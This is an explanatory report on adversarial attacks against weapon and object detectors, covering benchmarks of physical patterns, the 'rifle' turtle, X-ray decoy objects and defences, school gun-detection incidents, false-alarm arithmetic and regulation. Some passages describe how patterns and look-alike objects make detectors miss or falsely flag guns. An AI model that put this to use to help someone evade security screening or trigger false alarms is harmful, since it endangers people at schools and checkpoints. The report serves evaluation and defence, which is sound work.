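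Lian and colleagues measure an attack's success by the share of the detector's normal recall that it removes. The result is negative if the detector finds more people with the attack than without it, which happened with some of the patterns. They suggest that an eye-catching pattern can make the person wearing it easier to detect.

The attacks on cars reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, but those on people reduced it by less than 20%. The benchmark gives median success rates for ten of the attacks on people, including several patterned shirts, and these range from 0% to 7%. Road signs were even harder to hide. In a test at varying distances, none of three attacks lowered any detector's recall by more than about 7 percentage points.

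Patterns that covered the whole surface worked better than smaller ones. AdvTexture, the most effective of the attacks on people, cut one detector's recall from 87% to 74% with full coverage, but only to 81% with partial coverage. Even a pattern that fully covered a distant handgun would span only about 16 pixels in each direction.

A determined attacker might still succeed despite these low success rates. The benchmark reuses published patterns, many of them computed for older detectors, so it mostly measures how well patterns transfer between detectors. Someone with a copy of the target detector could compute a new pattern for it. But the simulator leaves out printing errors and real camera flaws, which would probably weaken the attacks further.

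The recall figures may also overstate the detectors' performance. Lian and colleagues describe the "50" in their main metric, mAR50, as a confidence threshold of 0.5, but in object detection it usually means an overlap of 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes. If that is the meaning here, the metric may count boxes with very low confidence scores, which a security system would discard.

### How much of the damage comes from the computation

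As a control, the benchmark includes cars that carry a random pattern instead of a computed one. The table shows recall in a small test of 100 images per pattern, taken from different viewing angles. ACTIVE, the strongest attack on cars, covers the whole vehicle.

| Detector | Ordinary car | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 71% | 44% | 30% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| YOLOv8 | 100% | 95% | 87% |
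| YOLOv5 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| DDQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Faster R-CNN lost 50 percentage points of recall under ACTIVE and 40 under the random pattern, so most of the loss came from the car's unfamiliar appearance rather than the attacker's calculation. Developers may be able to fix that part of the problem by adding objects with unusual colours and finishes to the training images. The newer detectors performed well against both patterns. Gun detectors based on recent YOLO versions may share some of this resistance, though retraining on a small collection of gun images could reduce it.

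Lian and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their results and the stronger ones in the original papers to those papers' easier test conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, darkness and long distances, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv7's score from 93 to 41, almost exactly as its developers had reported. But this explanation may be incomplete, because in the test of viewing angles, which wasn't designed to vary the weather or distance, YOLOv7 still found 97% of the cars under ACTIVE. The two tests may have used different metrics or different views of the car, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to weather and distance.

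### The turtle labelled "rifle"

The best-known physical attack involving a weapon label causes a false alarm. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern that made InceptionV3, a photograph classifier, label it "rifle". The researchers had picked that label at random. They also made a baseball that they wanted the classifier to label "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each object while moving around it.

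| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled plain prints of the same two objects correctly every time.

The paper defines success as the share of views in which the classifier gives the chosen label:

E[ C(t(x′), y_adv) ], averaged over views t from a range T

where x′ is the altered object, t(x′) is a picture of it from one view, and C is 1 if the classifier answers y_adv (here "rifle") and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the range T. A tester who includes only close, well-lit views will usually get a higher figure than one who includes distant views at dusk.

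In simulation, the average success rate was 96.4% for flat images and 83.4% for 3D objects seen from all sides. The 3D objects also needed a change about 100 times as large per pixel, by the paper's measure. The attack succeeded about as often on the printed turtle as on the average simulated object, even though the printer reproduced the colours inaccurately. It succeeded much less often on the printed baseball. Two printed objects are too few to show how much success an attacker typically loses in printing, but the difference between them suggests that the loss varies.

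When the classifier didn't label a photograph "rifle", it often labelled it "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle". A system that raises an alarm for any kind of gun would therefore have flagged more than 82% of the photographs.

The experiment doesn't show that the turtle would fool a gun detector. InceptionV3 must assign one of 1,000 labels to every picture, whereas a detector can report nothing. The researchers also had full access to the classifier, which is now about a decade old. Even if a detector raised an alert, an analyst would quickly reject it on seeing a turtle.

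### Harmless imitations in a baggage scanner

A baggage scanner removes much of the variation that weakens attacks on camera-based detectors, because it supplies its own beam, scans the bag at close range and is unaffected by weather. The bag's orientation and other contents still vary. Printed patterns barely show up in an X-ray scan, so physical tests use solid objects.

Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether neural networks can distinguish weapons from harmless metal objects of similar shape and material in X-ray images. They used two versions of each of three detector designs, one with a 50-layer backbone and one with a 101-layer backbone, and trained every version separately on two image collections. Dbf3 has 3,192 images of firearms, 1,204 of firearm parts and 3,207 of knives.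 SIXray10, which comes from another manufacturer's scanner, has 3,130 images of firearms and 1,953 of knives.

On new scans from the collection used in training, the detectors found between 83% and 100% of the prohibited items, with false positive rates of at most 0.36%. The team then tested the detectors on 200 scans of bags with real prohibited items and 200 of bags with only an imitation, all from a third manufacturer's scanner. Reporting a firearm, a firearm part or a knife in a bag with an imitation counted as a false positive.

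| Detector and backbone layers | Dbf3: true positives | Dbf3: false positives | SIXray10: true positives | SIXray10: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 50 | 85.5% | 21.0% | 74.4% | 10.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, 101 | 81.0% | 11.5% | 63.5% | 10.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, 50 | 73.5% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, 101 | 80.0% | 12.5% | 70.5% | 13.5% |
| RetinaNet, 50 | 74.5% | 18.1% | 43.0% | 5.5% |
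| RetinaNet, 101 | 80.0% | 20.6% | 40.5% | 5.0% |

Gaus and colleagues present the 5% false positive rate as promising, but the detector that achieved it missed almost 60% of the real items. The most accurate version, a 101-layer Faster R-CNN trained on Dbf3, flagged 11.5% of the imitations and missed 19% of the real items. With only 200 images of each kind, chance could move the 11.5% by four or five percentage points either way.

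The results suggest that the detectors rely partly on overall shape. A detector that used only the rough outline and the material would flag imitations about as often as real firearms. The most accurate version flagged real firearms seven times as often as imitations, so it must also have used finer details.

The change of scanner could account for some of the false positives. The detectors also missed more real items on the third scanner, which the imitations can't explain because they were in other bags. But a new scanner doesn't always make detection worse. When Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on one of the two main collections and tested them on the other, mAP was between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 within the same collection. The camera-based detectors in *CCTV-Gun* did far worse on unfamiliar footage of real crimes. To separate the effect of the scanner from that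 of the imitations, a tester would need bags from the third scanner that contain neither weapons nor imitations.

The team didn't optimize these imitations to fool a particular model, so they are more like the phones and wallets that confuse camera systems than like the turtle. An object optimized that way might cause more false alarms. The team used the imitations only for testing. An obvious next step would be to add some to the training data as harmless objects, as Dumitru and Spînu did with phones and wallets.

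### Three defences for X-ray detectors

Liu and colleagues showed that computer-designed metal objects can make X-ray detectors miss or mislabel knives and scissors, both in digitally altered scans and in a commercial scanner. They then tried three defences, again on knives and scissors but not guns.

The simplest defence is data augmentation. The researchers added one to four plain coloured patches at random to training scans, and mixed these scans with an equal number of unaltered ones. They also tried adversarial training on scans attacked with their own method. The table gives the mAP for both defences. The digital tests and the tests on real scans used different image collections.

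| Training | Digital, clean | Digital, attacked | Real scans, clean | Real scans, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 23.1 | 91.4 | 33.2 |
| With random patches | 73.9 | 46.7 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| On the specific attack | 73.5 | 53.5 | 91.1 | 59.2 |

Both defences kept mAP on clean scans within one point of the undefended detector's. Under attack, the random patches gave about 70% to 80% of the improvement that adversarial training gave, even though they require no attack. This comparison is rough because the adversarially trained detector had a different design, based on RobustDet. Even with the better defence, the attack still lowered mAP on real scans by about 32 points.

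Adversarial training with PGD, the general attack that makes small changes to every pixel, was far less useful, as the scores for two kinds of knife in the digital tests show.

| Training | Folding knives, clean | Folding knives, attacked | Multi-tool knives, clean | Multi-tool knives, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8 | 18.4 | 81.4 | 9.5 |
| On PGD | 77.1 | 20.2 | 86.6 | 5.3 |
| On the specific attack | 78.2 | 55.8 | 81.6 | 57.8 |

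The detector trained on PGD did no better than an undefended one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the metal object changing a small part of the scan a great deal, whereas PGD changes the whole scan slightly. Weaknesses in RobustDet may also be part of the reason, because it was later found to resist even PGD poorly when the attack took small steps. A stronger form of general training might have helped more, but this result gives developers no reason to expect training on pixel changes to protect a scanner against physical objects.

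The averages also don't show how poorly the adversarially trained detector did on utility knives. On real scans, its average precision for them was 70.6 without an attack, compared with 83.2 for the undefended detector. Under attack it was 17.5, compared with 37.4 for the detector trained with random patches. An airport that cared most about utility knives would do better with the simpler random-patch defence, despite its lower mAP.

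As in Winter and colleagues' training experiments, it is unclear whether the test attacks were computed against the defended detectors, but the objects differed from those in the training scans.

### Flagging attacked scans

The third defence was a separate classifier that labels each scan as attacked or clean. Liu and colleagues trained it on scans produced with an older attack and tested it against their own attack. It labelled between 57% and 77% of the scans correctly, and they concluded that it does not generalise to their attack.

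The classifier's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked scan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, was still between 96.5% and 98.9%. Because it ranked the scans so well, its low accuracy probably came from a badly placed threshold, which an operator could correct by setting a new one on clean scans.

If the scores for clean and attacked scans followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 98% would let the operator catch about 70% of attacked scans while flagging 1% of clean ones. That would be useful at a checkpoint where staff can search a few extra bags. The estimate assumes that the attacker hasn't also designed the object to fool the flagging classifier.

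### Human inspectors and later work

In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) still list adversarial perturbations among the conditions that existing X-ray detectors handle poorly, citing the attack by Liu and colleagues as evidence. Part of their own detector's training is meant to make it more robust to perturbations. However, its headline results, such as a recall of 93.9%, are for ordinary scans and don't show how it would perform against adversarial objects.

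Liu and colleagues point out that someone carrying a prohibited item would still find it hard to get through security, because human inspectors also check the luggage. They reported the attack and the defences to two X-ray inspection providers and to a user at an airport checkpoint, and advised the checkpoint to pay attention to its use of human inspectors.

This is a reasonable judgement, but they give no figures for how often inspectors would find the item, and a missing box could make inspectors less careful. Researchers could measure this by giving trained inspectors the same attacked scans with and without the software's boxes and comparing how many prohibited items they find.

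## What the record of deployed weapons detectors shows

Three incidents at American schools in 2025 show how gun detectors fail in everyday use. In one, the software raised no alarm before a fatal shooting, and in the other two it reported a gun that wasn't there. All three involved commercial systems from Omnilert or ZeroEyes, so they are direct evidence about weapons detection, unlike most experiments on attacks. None of the reports on these incidents describes an attempt to fool the software.

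### A gun outside the camera's view

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect the pistol.

According to Omnilert's explanation in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the gunman never brandished the weapon in view of a camera running the software. The company adds that the location had cameras, which suggests that the school had not switched on gun detection for all of them. Omnilert now recommends using it on every eligible camera.

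In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit its software. No court has ruled on the allegation.

If Omnilert's account is right, a more robust model would have made no difference, because a model can't detect a gun that isn't in the image. Someone who keeps a pistol hidden until the last moment gets the same result as a perfect vanishing attack, without knowing anything about the software. The shooting lasted 17 seconds, so even an alert at the first shot would have come too late for the police to stop it.

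### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, aged 16, was holding the bag while he and three other students waited for a lift home from football practice. According to the students' later lawsuit, the software's confidence was 90%. The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded the alert.

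The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), except the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
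| 7.21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

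The cancellation had come 17 minutes before the police arrived. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why it had no effect, and The Baltimore Banner describes the office's November 2025 report in detail. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Someone who does this on a phone can easily miss the later message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

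In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation of the alert. School officials say she didn't know it had been cancelled. Under the district's procedure, principals receive these alerts only for information, and central safety staff decide whether to call the police.

Accounts of the software's mistake also vary. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Both explanations describe an ordinary object that resembled a weapon, like the phones Dumitru and Spînu added to their training data. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would not obviously help with such objects.

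Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part in the alert. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software responds to objects and doesn't consider race or gender. That reasoning isn't conclusive, because a detector that isn't given a person's race could still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if an object contrasts less with darker skin. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would provide better evidence.

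Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The district's superintendent took the same position. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, school officials and police officers. They want damages and a court order that stops the district from using the system until it improves its training and procedures (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*). Omnilert then apologised to the students for what they had gone through. It said its system sends on anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. No court has ruled on the students' claims.

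### The clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a ZeroEyes system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes analysts check each image before the company alerts a school, so an analyst had apparently accepted this one.

The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the clarinet in the image may have looked like a gun to a person as well as to the software.

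The incident resembles a fabrication attack in its effect, though nothing suggests that the student meant to trigger the detector. Anyone who wanted to cause a false alarm could use a toy gun or a suitably held instrument, without access to the model. Such an object may also work better than a computed pattern like the one on the "rifle" turtle, because an analyst might mistake a blurred image of a clarinet at someone's shoulder for a gun.

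### What the companies' figures count

ZeroEyes had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients across the United States in 2026 by the time one of its executives spoke to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. More than 160 of those alerts, about 4%, led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to arrest them.

These figures show that the alerts sometimes lead to police action, but not how many of the 4,000 alerts involved a real gun. Some alerts may have been false alarms, and some may have shown guns that people were carrying legally. A security officer at a school that uses the system told KTNV that ZeroEyes notifies the school even when something is only "somewhat suspicious", so the total may include alerts that nobody treated as a confirmed gun. An apprehension also doesn't establish that the person was about to shoot anyone.

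Published counts of the guns ZeroEyes has detected are hard to compare. Intel reports a little over 1,000 verified dispatches for actual weapons, while ZeroEyes told Undark it had detected more than 1,000 guns, "fake and real". A press release from ZeroEyes (2026) claims thousands of accurate firearm detections. The dates and definitions may differ, but a buyer can't tell from these numbers how many real guns the system has found.

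More is known about Baltimore County because of the inspector general's investigation. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required such a call.

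The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* concludes from this that 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews rightly calls that an overstatement, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But even if a tenth of the forwarded alerts were justified for these reasons, 90% would still be false.

None of these figures gives the miss rate. Calculating it requires knowing how many guns people carried openly past the cameras, including those the software never flagged. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose AI detection system identified six real firearms, which could be six out of six or six out of sixty. A vendor or a school could estimate the miss rate by having staff carry inert guns past the cameras at an empty site, at set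 distances and in different light.

Independent evidence is also thin. The criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. He co-authored a 2024 paper emphasising that there is little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in places like schools.

### Six alerts a day from an almost perfect detector

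Baltimore County connected its detector to more than 7,000 cameras. If the software analyses one frame a second from each of 7,000 cameras, it examines

7,000 × 86,400 = 604.8 million frames a day

Almost none of the frames show a gun. The table gives the number of false alerts for three assumed error rates, counting each wrongly flagged frame as one alert.

| False alarms per frame | False alerts a day | False alerts a year |
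|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 605 | 221,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 6 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.6 | 220 |

If someone carries a gun in view of a camera once a year and the detector always finds it, an error rate of one in 100 million would give staff about 2,200 false alerts for each real one. A detector with a tenth of that error rate would still produce about 220. The low share of alerts that needed the police in Baltimore County is therefore what one would expect even from very accurate software.

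The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That would be about one in 50 million frames, assuming 7,000 cameras and one frame a second, or one in 68 million with the 9,500 cameras given in the inspector general's report. The claim comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it's plausible, since 12 a day over two years is about 8,800 and the inspector general counted thousands of alerts. If Omnilert's staff had already removed 96% of the flagged objects, leaving these 12, the software itself was flagging about 300 a day, or one in two million frames with 7,000 cameras.

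These error rates are rough because real systems don't treat each frame separately. At one frame per second, a phone that looks like a gun for ten seconds appears in ten frames but may cause only one alert.

### Why lost accuracy matters here

Adversarial training usually reduces a model's accuracy on unaltered images. If just one percentage point of that loss came from wrongly flagging harmless frames, a system with 7,000 cameras would produce six million extra false alerts a day.

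No school would accept that, so the operator would raise the confidence threshold until the number of alerts was tolerable again. The detector would then miss more real guns, as the made-up detector B did in the earlier comparison at a fixed false alarm rate.

Published clean accuracy is far too coarse to predict how many false alerts a detector will produce. Researchers usually report it to a tenth of a percentage point, which is about 600,000 frames a day in this example. Of two models with the same reported accuracy, one could produce six false alerts a day and the other 6,000.

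The loss might be small. Adversarial training could even remove some false alarms, if the ordinary model reports guns because of fragile features that also occur by chance in harmless scenes. Nobody seems to have tested this on a weapon detector.

### What human review can catch

People reviewed the images at both Kenwood and Oviedo. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff forwarded the picture of Allen, and the district's safety staff rejected it within two minutes. Some such disagreements are inevitable because Omnilert's policy is to forward anything that might be a gun. In Oviedo, the analyst apparently accepted the software's detection.

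Reviewers should be good at rejecting computed patterns, since a patch or a patterned jacket rarely looks like a gun to a person. They are less reliable with objects that do look like guns, especially when the picture is small and blurred and they have only seconds to decide.

The number of false alerts matters even if reviewers are careful. If they wrongly accept one in a thousand, six false alerts a day would send police to a school for no reason about twice a year. Sixty a day would do so about 22 times a year, and tired reviewers might also make more mistakes. A fall in clean accuracy can therefore lead to more armed responses, unless the operator accepts more missed guns.

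A correct review also has to reach everyone who saw the alert. The inspector general recommended three changes to address problems that a more robust detector would not fix: the district should reconsider how many people receive alerts, staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same information, and executive staff and the police should train on the procedures twice a year. The district said that administrators had received training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records.

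The analysts in ZeroEyes' operations centre don't see live video, and their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects privacy, as the company says, but it also means the analysts can't spot a gun that the software misses, including one hidden by a vanishing attack.

### Ordinary error or attack

According to the available accounts, the gun at Antioch was out of view, and the software at Kenwood and Oviedo mistook a harmless object for a gun. There is no sign in any of the three incidents that anyone altered an image or wore a pattern to fool the software.

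Even if there were no reported attacks on deployed weapons detectors, that would be weak evidence that none had happened. A successful vanishing attack produces no alert, so staff have no reason to examine the footage unless someone later fires the gun or finds it. If the attacker uses the gun, investigators may blame the missed detection on distance or bad light. A fabrication attack looks like an ordinary false alarm, and staff who cancel several a day are unlikely to ask whether someone caused one on purpose. Vendors also publish little about their detectors' errors.

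If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of ten attacks would become public would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

There are also reasons to think such attacks are rare. Hiding a gun under a coat is easier than computing an adversarial pattern, commercial models are closed, and physical attacks often failed in the trials with cars and people. These reasons are better evidence than the lack of reports, although they apply less well to baggage scanners.

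An operator could look for attacks by keeping the footage from any incident and running a different detector on it. If the second detector easily finds a gun that the first one missed at close range and in good light, the case is worth investigating. The mismatch wouldn't prove an attack, since detectors also give different results on ordinary images. The check would also miss an attack that works on both detectors.

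### What official texts ask for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when they happen. Attacks that change the input to a finished model are called "evasion" attacks, and they include vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. NIST discusses defences against evasion including adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which adds noise to many copies of an input) and formal verification, and warns that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum robust accuracy or test that a gun detector has to pass.

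The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 explicitly covers adversarial examples. Providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. The article gives no figures for these requirements and doesn't require adversarial training.

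These duties apply to a weapons detector only if it counts as high-risk, and many probably don't. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't mention weapons detection. Its biometrics entry covers systems that identify or categorise people or recognise their emotions, not ones that look only for objects. Its education entry covers uses such as admissions, grading and detecting cheating in tests.

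The closest match is an entry for systems that dispatch emergency services, including the police, or decide which calls take priority. A detector that automatically calls the police might fall under it, but one that only alerts a human reviewer probably wouldn't. A court or regulator could read the text differently.

Airport baggage scanners come under separate EU rules on aviation security. The AI Act affects them indirectly, because the European Commission must take into account requirements such as those in Article 15 when it adopts technical rules for security equipment that uses AI.

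The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act doesn't cover a school in Maryland or Florida that buys its detector from an American company, but US regulators can still act against misleading advertising. In a 2024 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners for school entrances, from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's scanners aren't camera-based gun detectors, but a vendor that advertised such a detector as resistant to attack would presumably also need evidence for the claim.
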